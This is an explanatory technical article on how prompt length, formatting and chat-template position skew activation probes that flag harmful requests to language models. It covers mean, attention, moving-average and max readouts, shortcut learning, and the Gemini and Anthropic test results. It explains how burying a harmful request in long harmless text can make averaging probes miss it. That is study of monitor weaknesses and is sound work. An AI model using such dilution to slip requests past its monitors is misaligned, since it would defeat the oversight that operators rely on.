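# Prompt length, formatting and chat position as sources of error in harmfulness probes

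## How a probe scores a prompt, and how an irrelevant feature gains weight

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations and scores how likely a prompt is to be a harmful request. Companies that serve language models use such classifiers to detect, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack, so they can refuse the request or run a slower check on it. Probes are appealing because they cost little to run. The model already computes the activations to answer the prompt, and the probe adds very little arithmetic. Google runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of its better probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing the same job.

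The score should depend on what the user is asking for, but it can also change with the number of tokens in the prompt, markdown or code formatting, the presence of a system prompt (the developer's instructions ahead of the conversation), and where the request appears in the conversation. These are nuisance variables, properties that can shift the score without changing whether the request is harmful.

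### From text to score

A user might ask "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Before the model processes the question, software wraps it in the chat template, the fixed markup that separates system, user, assistant and tool messages. A tokeniser then cuts the whole string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, five tokens follow the question. The first closes the user's turn, and the other four open the assistant's reply.

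The model processes these tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes one vector per token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Each token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of the message can carry information about the content of the whole request, as well as its length and the markup around it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, takes the activation at the marker that closes the user's turn, in the last layer, and feeds it to a logistic regression. Other layers and positions did better on some datasets and worse on others. Writing h for the activation, the probe computes

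s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of 4,096 weights, b is an offset, and w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The developer obtains w and b by fitting them to prompts with known labels. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s) turns the score into an estimated probability of harm, and the monitor flags the prompt if that probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold of one half corresponds to s = 0.

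*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that, under this formula, only movement along w changes the score. If extra text changes the activation from h to h + δ, the score changes by exactly w·δ, so a change at right angles to w has no effect, however large it is. The model's activations can therefore encode prompt length without length affecting the score. Length becomes a problem when it moves the activations along w.

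A prompt has many tokens but the probe must produce one score, so the developer also needs a readout, a rule for which activations to use and how to combine them. A single-token readout uses the activation at one fixed place, usually the end of the user's message, as Fomin's does. A pooled readout combines activations from many tokens, using a mean, a maximum or learned weights. The simplest pooled probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison computes w·h for every token and averages the results. Both kinds are in current use. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests a single-position probe and four pooled ones on the same prompts.

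### Measuring the errors

At a given threshold, a probe's miss rate is the share of harmful prompts it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the harmful mean is d standard deviations above the harmless mean, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

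A probe can have a good AUROC and still be a bad monitor, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. To measure how far scores drift in practice, Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share the same alarming words, and set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, depending on the model.

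Harmful requests are also rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. Among a million requests, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 9,990 false flags and at most 1,000 true ones. Kramár and colleagues accordingly weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss when they choose a threshold. For the same reason, a common metric is the share of harmful prompts a probe flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. David and Fomin treat this 1% rate as the strict operating point of a deployed monitor. Setting the threshold requires only a sample of normal traffic, with no harmful examples.

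All of these figures describe only the prompts used to measure them. Distribution shift occurs when the prompts a probe is used on differ from those it was trained on. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) define it for this setting to mean that the mix of prompts and the share of malicious ones may change, but the correct label of any given prompt stays the same. They trained a detector on one month of real chatbot traffic and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Their detector was a text classifier, not a probe, but the definition applies whatever input a classifier takes.

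### Two ways for a nuisance variable to enter

Prompt length can affect a probe's score through the training data. If harmful examples tend to be longer than harmless ones, length predicts the label, and fitting will give weight to whatever part of the activation tracks length. A nuisance variable that gains weight this way is called a shortcut. Length can also affect the score through the readout, even when it doesn't correlate with the label in training. Averaging over all tokens shrinks the contribution of one harmful sentence as the text around it grows. The averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues, trained without long-context prompts, missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and 99.13% of long ones.

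In the formula, the training data shape w, and the readout determines how h changes with length or position. Balancing the training set by length therefore doesn't change the averaging in the readout.

Shortcuts of the first kind get into datasets by accident. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) disclose that the text wrapped around each request in one of their test scenarios contained item numbers that correlated with the label. They fixed the numbering in a later study. In another scenario, the length of the model's reply alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama-3.1-8B, though only 0.64 to 0.71 on the other model families. Because this result concerns reply length rather than prompt length, it applies to harmfulness probes only by analogy.

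The clearest measurement comes from the related task of detecting prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built a baseline classifier that used no model activations, only seven numbers about the conversation (four for position and three for text lengths). On the usual test for such probes, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes themselves.

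A baseline that high shows that the probe could have learned the shortcut and that the test could not have revealed whether it relied on it. It doesn't measure how much weight the probe gave the shortcut. Not every dataset offers the shortcut, either. On XSTest, Tsatsos found that the number of characters in a prompt had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, so a probe trained there has little to gain from length.

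### A worked example with two features

Suppose a probe has just two inputs, u and z. The first, u, measures harmful content. It is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The second, z, is the prompt's length on a standardised scale, and in the training data it happens to have the same two distributions. Within each class, u and z are independent.

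With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the best possible score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable the observed values are under "harmful" than under "harmless". For u this is

[(u + 1)² − (u − 1)²] / 2 = 2u

and for z it is likewise 2z. Independence lets the two add, so the best score is s = 2u + 2z. Length gets the same weight as content, and no flaw in the training procedure is to blame. On these data it is the right answer.

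Including length also raises the probe's AUROC. With length, the score averages +4 on harmful prompts and −4 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.83. The means are therefore about 2.83 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(2), or 0.98. With u alone, the means are 2 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is Φ(√2), or 0.92. A developer who compared the two probes on held-out data from the same source would keep length.

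The following cases apply the same probe to different traffic. If every prompt is short, z averages −1 in both classes. Harmful prompts then score 2 − 2 = 0 on average, so the probe misses half of them at a threshold of 0. If every prompt is long, harmless prompts average −2 + 2 = 0, and the probe flags half of them at the same threshold. If the link between length and harmfulness reverses, so that harmful prompts are the short ones, both classes average 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. The last two columns below use a second threshold, 2.58, which gives 1% false alarms on the training distribution.

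| Traffic | AUROC | Misses at threshold 0 | False alarms at threshold 0 | Detection at threshold 2.58 | False alarms at threshold 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.98 | 8% | 8% | 69% | 1% |
| All prompts short | 0.84 | 50% | 8% | 18% | 1% |
| All prompts long | 0.84 | 8% | 50% | 69% | 18% |
| Link reversed | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 18% | 18% |
| Any of these, content only | 0.92 | 16% | 16% | 37% | 1% |

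(The content-only probe in the last row has its own threshold for 1% false alarms.)

Recalibrating the probe by moving its threshold would only partly fix the two middle cases. False alarms on long prompts would return to 1%, but detection would fall to 18%, half of what content alone achieves, because the term 2z only adds noise to every score once length no longer differs between the classes.

No prompt's label changed in this example, so it fits Piet and colleagues' definition of distribution shift. The meaning of the pair (u, z) did change. The full text of a prompt is enough to determine whether it is harmful, but a two-number summary must be combined with facts about who sends long prompts and why.

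Real probes may do worse than the one in the example, because ordinary fitting can give a shortcut more weight than it deserves. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this to the penalty on large weights that logistic regression normally includes. If one direction in the activations has 25 times the variance of another, it needs only a fifth of the weight to produce the same spread in the score. Because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, the penalty for using that direction is a twenty-fifth as large. Fitting therefore favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions are relevant.

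Their simulation has the same structure as the example above, with a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise coordinates. The core feature separates the classes almost perfectly on its own. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training cases and has five times the core feature's scale. Plain logistic regression relied on the spurious feature anyway, used the noise coordinates to memorise the remaining 10%, and did badly once the spurious feature stopped predicting the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), an earlier theoretical paper, proves a related result for linear classifiers that maximise the margin between classes. Under stated conditions, the weight on the spurious feature has a lower bound above zero, even though the other features are enough to separate the classes.

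A probe needs spare coordinates to memorise the exceptions, and probes have plenty. Tsatsos, for example, fits 3,584 to 5,120 weights to 450 prompts. One would have to measure whether prompt length lies along a high-variance direction in a given model. Holstege and colleagues used standard benchmarks for spurious correlation and do not address this question.

### Is length legitimate evidence?

Length can be real evidence of a jailbreak, not just an accident of the dataset, so it is not obvious that a probe should ignore it. Many jailbreaks are long because they wrap a forbidden question in a role-play scenario or a page of invented rules. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, the jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as regular prompts, and grew longer from month to month. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) gives an average of 677 tokens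 for jailbreaks written by people, compared with 15 for the bare forbidden questions.

In the worked example, let the average of z in actual traffic be +m for harmful prompts and −m for harmless ones, so that m = 1 matches the association in training and m = 0 means no association. The AUROC of the score 2u + 2z is then Φ(1 + m), which is higher than the 0.92 from content alone only if m exceeds √2 − 1, about 0.41. The objection is therefore partly right, since the association can lose more than half its strength and the probe still does better with length than without it. Below that threshold, including length makes the probe worse, and the operator, who has no labels for live traffic, cannot tell from the probe's scores whether m is above or below 0.41.

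The association between length and harmfulness is likely to shift as attacks change. Prompt lengths in *JailbreakRadar* range from 677 tokens for human-written attacks down to 38 for prompts in Zulu, and *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also finds that length varies significantly between jailbreak strategies. A new family of attacks can therefore break the association even if nobody designed it to. Plain harmful questions already break it. They average 15 tokens, so a probe that has learned "long means harmful" from jailbreaks will give them lower scores. Harmless prompts can also be long, since people paste in whole documents and code repositories.

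Even while length remains associated with harmfulness, a probe that relies on it wrongly flags long harmless prompts more often than short ones. In the example, the probe wrongly flags 8% of harmless prompts overall, but half of those whose length is typical of a harmful prompt (z = 1).

Length can still be a useful feature if someone keeps checking it. Piet and colleagues found that the general-purpose jailbreaks in their data changed slowly enough for weekly retraining on the detector's own labels to keep up. A probe that is trained once and never updated lacks this protection, and in that case the objection seems to me too optimistic about uncontrolled traffic.

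### What happens on a dataset the probe has never seen

The standard check on a classifier is cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts, training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until each part has been the test set. This is nearly useless for detecting a shortcut. If long prompts are mostly harmful in the pooled data, they are mostly harmful in every part of it, so a probe that learned to rely on length in training also scores well in testing. Kale and Vishwanath make this point about position in the conversation, and it holds for any nuisance variable that the training and test data share.

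Fomin replaced the random split with a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which the probe is trained on every dataset but one and tested on the one left out. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts. They included prompt injections and attempts to extract a password as well as harmful requests and jailbreaks, so the probe was a broader detector than a pure harmfulness probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Across four models from three families, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

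The probe correctly classified 99.2% of held-out Enron business emails as harmless when its training data included other Enron emails. Without any Enron emails in training, it classified 82.6% correctly, so it flagged roughly one ordinary email in six. When HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, was left out of training instead, the probe caught only 42.8% of those requests.

Shortcuts were available to the probe, but they may not explain the whole gap. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so anything that identifies a prompt's source also reveals its label, and a classifier could identify the source from the probe's activations 89% of the time. Fomin looked for the responsible features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features that are easier to interpret. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut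 if leaving out a single dataset cut its weight by more than half. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this criterion.

Removing all 14 features lowered the AUROC only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and David and Fomin repeat this caution in their follow-up. The experiment is also limited because it used the probe built on autoencoder features, averaged over the datasets with both classes, rather than the raw-activation probe that produced the 0.912. Fomin's explanation for the small change is that other features compensate. If so, information about the source may be spread over so many of the autoencoder's 131,072 features that deleting 14 removes little of it. The result is also consistent with the shortcuts mattering little and the probe doing worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack, which would produce a gap without any nuisance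 variable.

Part of the gap may also come from pooling the scores. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and the AUROC of 0.912 is calculated from all those scores together, so an offset between probes lowers it even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold did vary widely, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. A new dataset differs from the old ones in topic, style, length and formatting all at once, so only tests that change one property and hold the request fixed can show how much of the 8 to 16.5 points comes from each.

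## Prompt length when the probe combines many tokens

Of these properties, length has the effect on a pooled probe that is easiest to predict, because the probe's score is calculated from every token in the prompt. Averaging over tokens lets harmless text cancel out a harmful passage, which causes misses. If the probe takes the maximum instead, more harmless text means more chances for some token to score high, which causes false alarms. Most pooled designs are meant to avoid one of these errors without causing the other.

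### Averages dilute a harmful passage

For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, and leaving out the offset b, the mean probe's score is

s = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score +4 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of n tokens, the total is 200 − (n − 50), so the mean score is s = 250/n − 1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the request in a 100-token prompt, where s = 1.5, but misses it in a 10,000-token prompt, where s = −0.975. The sign changes at 250 tokens, where harmless tokens outnumber harmful ones by four to one.

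As the prompt grows, the score approaches −1, the average score of the surrounding text. Lowering the threshold for long prompts can catch the request again, but only up to some length. In the example, adding the request to harmless text raises the score by 250/n, which is only 0.025 at 10,000 tokens. The scores of harmless documents probably differ by more than that, since some are about network security and others about gardening.

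The effect of prompt length can be calculated exactly for some truth probes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines contrast pairs, two versions of a prompt that differ only at the end. Subtracting one version from the other cancels everything before the end, so the mean-pooled difference equals the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. The median prompt had 17 to 20 tokens in one dataset and 194 to 196 in another, so averaging shrank the signal about ten times as much in the second. On the dataset with short prompts, removing the division lowered the share of claims that one type of probe classified as true from 66% to 55%.

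An attention probe replaces the equal weights with learned ones. With a single attention head, its score is

s = Σ aⱼ(v·yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

Here yⱼ is the token's activation after a small neural network transforms it, v turns it into a score, and q sets how much weight the token gets. Kramár and colleagues add up several such heads, each with its own q and v. The softmax probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) is similar but derives the weight from the token's own score.

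The weights still sum to 1, so harmless tokens get some of the weight. If q·y is 5 higher for the 50 harmful tokens than for the rest, each harmful token has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. The prompt then scores +3.97 at 100 tokens, +1.14 at 10,000 and −0.96 at 900,000. The score still changes sign, but at about 29,700 tokens instead of 250.

Raising the advantage from 5 to 8.5 would keep the score above 0 even at 900,000 tokens. The advantage needed grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a probe could plausibly learn it, but training only on short prompts does little to push the advantage that high.

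### Maxima give harmless text more chances

A maximum avoids dilution by ignoring everything but the highest score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, introduced a smoothed version for detecting jailbreaks, because mean probes did worse on long inputs. They train a mean probe as usual, but when they use it they keep a running average of the token scores,

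Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁, with E₀ = 0

and take the highest value it reaches. This running average is called an exponential moving average, or EMA. At their setting of α = 0.5, the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so the probe responds to a few words at a time however long the prompt is. On prompts about biological weapons, it performed between two dedicated classifiers that cost about 2% and 9% as much to run as the largest model. The mean probe did worse than a classifier costing 0.6%.

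Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can be computed as a moving average. Each new token moves the score by a fraction β of the difference between the token's own score and the average so far. For a mean, β is 1/n, where n is the number of tokens so far. For attention, β is the token's weight divided by the total weight so far. In both cases β tends to shrink as the prompt grows, so a harmful sentence near the end of a long prompt barely moves the score. An exponential moving average (EMA) fixes β at a constant α, which removes the dependence on length.

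The two versions of the EMA probe differ in whether they limit each token's score before averaging, which affects false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first convert each token's score to a value between 0 and 1, so a single token can raise the average by at most one half. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, which have no upper limit, so one extreme token can be enough to trigger a flag.

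MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the averaging altogether. Each head h takes its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ(vₕ·yⱼ)

*Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as a baseline, describes it as appealing because one salient token can trigger a head regardless of how many irrelevant tokens surround it. But a harmless salient token can trigger a head in the same way.

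Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. If tokens were independent, the chance that at least one token in a harmless prompt of n tokens scores above it would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. That is about 1% at 1,000 tokens, 9.5% at 10,000, and over 99.9% at 900,000.

Real tokens are not independent. Each activation depends on the text before it, neighbouring tokens belong to the same phrase, and a codebase repeats the same names hundreds of times. False firings therefore tend to cluster. One file about password cracking might produce dozens, while thousands of other files produce none. If false firings came in clusters of 100 at the same average rate, a 900,000-token prompt would contain 0.09 clusters on average, and the false-alarm rate would be about 9%. Adding text after a passage still cannot lower the maximum, because the earlier activations stay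 the same, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

Raising the threshold for long prompts can offset some of this inflation. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, the threshold would have to rise from about 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the mean to keep false alarms at 1% as prompts grow from 1,000 to 900,000 tokens. The higher threshold is workable as long as harmful passages still score above it.

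The last readout combines averaging and a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues introduced a probe that averages the scores in every window of fixed length and takes the highest window. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights inside the window. For a window of 10 tokens ending at token t,

v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, summed over j = t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the token's score, and the output is the largest v̄ₜ. A harmful phrase now competes with at most nine other tokens, so dilution stops growing with the prompt. The window also dampens isolated spikes. With equal weights, one token at +4 among nine at −1 gives −0.5, where a plain maximum would give +4. But the learned weights can undo this protection. If the spike also has the attention advantage of 5 from the earlier example, it takes 94% of the window's weight and the window scores +3.7.

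### Results on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested all five readouts as detectors of cyber misuse, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on 3,175 examples and set the thresholds on separate prompts. Neither set included long-context prompts. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

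The long test prompts were close to Gemini's maximum input length, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To build the harmless prompts, the team took ordinary coding queries, had Gemini recall several GitHub repositories with related content, and placed the code before or after the query. They built the long attacks in a similar way, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

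| Readout | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| EMA with a maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, per-head maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
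| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

Both predicted errors appeared. The two averages missed most long attacks and almost never flagged a long harmless prompt, while the maxima caught nearly every long attack but raised many more false alarms. Only rolling attention kept both errors low without training on long prompts, which is partly why the team selected it for further experiments.

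When they introduce MultiMax, Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe over-triggers, or raises false alarms, on long inputs. But in their results table, the probe flags no long harmless prompts and misses 87.88% of long attacks. Results in an appendix, which use a different rule for setting thresholds, show the same pattern (0.00% and 92.21%). The tables are more reliable than the text here because they are consistent with each other and with the formula.

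That appendix also helps explain the 82.14% false-alarm rate of the 20-head MultiMax probe. The second rule gives misses a fifth of their previous weight, which leads to higher thresholds. With this rule, the probe flagged 23.40% of long harmless prompts and still missed only 0.87% of long attacks. Much of the original error therefore arose because scores on long prompts shifted upward past a threshold chosen on short prompts, and the probe could still distinguish many of the harmless prompts from attacks. These results don't show that the number of heads caused the jump from 7.76% to 82.14%, because each figure describes one trained probe and MultiMax probes varied widely between random starting points.

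Small differences in the miss rates are weak evidence that one probe is better than another. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attacks but excluded 1,711 whose requests also appeared in the short training data, leaving 436. Every long-attack miss rate they report, except that of the probe trained on long prompts, matches a whole number of misses out of 231 after rounding, which suggests that the final test set had 231 attacks. If so, the selected probe missed 7 and the EMA probe missed 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

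Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false alarm rate of 1.17%. This fits the earlier calculation that attention needed only a somewhat larger advantage for harmful tokens. (The 1.34% is not a multiple of 1/231, so this row may describe a slightly different set of prompts.) But training took 22 times the resources. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out.

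Kramár and colleagues argue that a probe with a better readout can do about as well without training on long prompts. The selected probe's overall weighted error supports this, at 2.64% compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. They also cite a probe found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. That probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. AlphaEvolve trained its candidates on short prompts but used error rates on some long ones to choose between them, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle long prompts when none were used to develop it.

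### What the Gemini comparison isolates

The long prompts differ from the short ones in more than length. Adding repositories fills the prompt with code and moves the request relative to the start and end, and the requests in the long attacks come from a separate set. The rise in the mean probe's miss rate therefore cannot be attributed to length alone. The published miss rate pools all three positions of the request, so readers cannot tell from it whether position mattered.

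The choice of repositories may also have made the test easier for probes that take a maximum. Gemini picked code related to each query, and code related to a cyberattack request could include security tools. Such a probe might flag those files without responding to the request. This could explain some of the very low miss rates, and a control that pairs the same repositories with a harmless request would show whether it does.

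The readouts can be compared more cleanly because they scored the same prompts. The EMA and mean probes' weights were trained in exactly the same way, but the EMA probe missed 1.73% of long attacks, while the mean probe missed 99.13%. The individual token scores must still have contained a usable signal, which the mean probe lost by averaging them. The attention probe's weighted average also lost a usable signal, since replacing it with a maximum after training cut misses from 87.88% to zero. The team chose the threshold and starting point separately for each readout, but that could hardly account for differences this large.

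A long prompt can weaken detection even when no pooling formula dilutes the signal. Kramár and colleagues also gave the text of each prompt to language models and asked for a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks and 8.58% of short ones, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks and 11.37% of short ones.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) isolates dilution better by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding only harmless ones. It measures length in sentences because token counts vary with wording and tokeniser. As harmless sentences were added, language models found fewer of the harmful ones, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were harmful. These results come from the models' own answers, not probe scores, but if a model loses track of a harmful sentence, its activations may contain less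 information about it for any readout to detect.

### Evidence in one place or in many

Maxima do better in the Gemini results partly because each long attack contains a short request buried in unrelated code. When the evidence is spread through the text, averaging can be better. McKenzie and colleagues compared six readouts on Llama-3.3-70B for detecting high-stakes conversations, those whose outcome could have serious real-world consequences. Attention, softmax and mean probes did best. The maximum and the rolling maximum nearly matched them on a dataset of medical dialogues but not in general. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the maxima probably did worse because the label often depends on the whole conversation.

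*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found the reverse for hallucinations, where a model states something false. With the same features and tuning budget, max-pooling beat mean-pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. A hallucination may be only one wrong name or date, which an average can hide.

Harmfulness has some of both. A single sentence can contain the whole request, but the words around it may determine whether it is harmful. Questions about spreading a virus are harmless from someone playing *Plague Inc.*, a game about pandemics. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that existing probes raise false alarms in such cases because a few alarming terms dominate the score. They therefore train a probe to look for evidence in several windows of text. It averages the token scores in every window of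 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ for the window ending at token t, and then averages the K highest windows:

z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest-scoring windows

A second term in the training objective penalises uneven window scores only on harmless examples. He and colleagues found that also applying it to harmful examples made detection worse, since real evidence of harm can be scattered.

They measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On biological-weapons tests with Llama-3.1-8B, their probe scored 82.15%, compared with 65.35% for a probe with the same 16-token windows but a different training objective, and 56.50% for rolling attention.

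The last figure is an average of two very different results. Rolling attention scored 93.41% when the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations, and 19.58% when they were conversations about biology. The new probe scored 96.00% and 68.29% on the same two sets. Rolling attention thus did well among code repositories but badly when harmless text shared its vocabulary with harmful text. A low false-alarm rate on long prompts holds only for the kind of text those prompts contain.

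Despite its purpose, the formula doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from separate parts of the text. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so with the default K = 8, all eight windows can come from a stretch of 23 tokens. The method therefore depends more on a sustained phrase than on several distinct passages. Performance improved as K rose from 4 to 8 but fell at 16, a drop He and colleagues attribute to weak windows diluting the strong ones.

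The change also applies mainly to training. In use, the probe takes a slow exponential moving average of the window scores (α = 0.1) and flags an exchange if this average crosses the threshold at any token. The result still depends on the maximum over the whole text, so longer texts can still inflate the score. He and colleagues report that the probe still struggles with long professional conversations full of technical terms. Their weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, roughly 1/300 the length of the Gemini prompts, so they do not test the method at extreme lengths.

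### Probes that score a conversation as it grows

The 16-token windows come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic system that monitors both the user's prompt and the model's reply. Its probe has to produce a score at every token, before the rest of the conversation exists. A single flag stops the reply, so the decision about a whole conversation again depends on the maximum score over time.

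The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which is a problem when a conversation starts out harmless and turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score up throughout, including over the harmless opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead give each position its own loss, with weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening scores low and so gets almost no weight. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the highest peak, so training pushes down exactly the scores that a maximum would pick up. This should reduce inflation at the lengths that occur in training, though it offers no guarantee beyond them.

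The 16-token average keeps a single extreme token from flagging an entire exchange. Among the versions tested, the probe with both changes let through the fewest attacks, and the one with neither let through the most. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system, cut off at 20,000 tokens.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the fixed window with a learned memory and handles conversations of up to 221,184 tokens. Its probe reduces each activation to 64 features and passes them to a small recurrent network, which updates its memory as

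hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜcₜ

The network computes both the new content cₜ and the update rate gₜ from the current token. This is a moving average like the EMA, except that the rate can change from token to token. In principle, the probe can learn to keep gₜ near zero through pages of irrelevant text, so an earlier harmful passage doesn't fade. It is compared with attention over the whole conversation and with attention over recent tokens plus a recurrent summary of the rest.

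Anthropic's system uses the probe only as a first filter. During a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. These averages cover traffic of every length, so we can't tell from them whether long conversations are escalated or flagged disproportionately often. With a second classifier, missing a harmful request is worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm caused by inflation on a long harmless prompt only leads to one extra check, while the second classifier never sees a harmful request hidden by dilution. An operator with a second stage therefore has good reason to prefer a maximum, as long as the extra checks don't use too much compute.

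## Where a single-token probe reads, and what the end of the prompt does to it

A single-token probe scores one activation, so it has no pooling step that could dilute a long prompt's score or give it more chances to score high. Prompt length can still affect the score, but only by changing that activation, which also depends on which token the developer picks and what the user typed just before it.

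### The last five tokens

In Llama-3.1's template, every prompt that is ready for a reply ends in the same five tokens. Fomin lists them, counting back from the end:

| Place | Token number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 128009 | Marker that closes the user's turn |
| −4 | 128006 | Marker that opens the header of the next turn |
| −3 | 78191 | The word "assistant" |
| −2 | 128007 | Marker that closes the header |
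| −1 | 271 | Two line breaks |

"Last token" can therefore mean the token at −5 or the one at −1. Fomin's default is −5, the marker that comes right after the user's text. The model starts its reply from −1.

Before the first layer, the activation at each of these places is the same for every prompt, because it depends only on the token. Everything the probe can learn about the request arrives through attention, the step in each layer that lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. For token i, an attention head computes a relevance score ℓᵢⱼ for every token j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights:

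aᵢⱼ = exp(ℓᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ℓᵢₖ), summed over k = 0 to i

An attention head gives a weight to the current token and each token before it. It computes a vector from each token's activations, multiplies each vector by its weight, and adds them up. Llama-3.1-8B has many such heads in each of its 32 layers, so information from the first word of a long prompt can reach the closing marker directly or through any token in between. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the last token as a single state that has attended to all the text before it.

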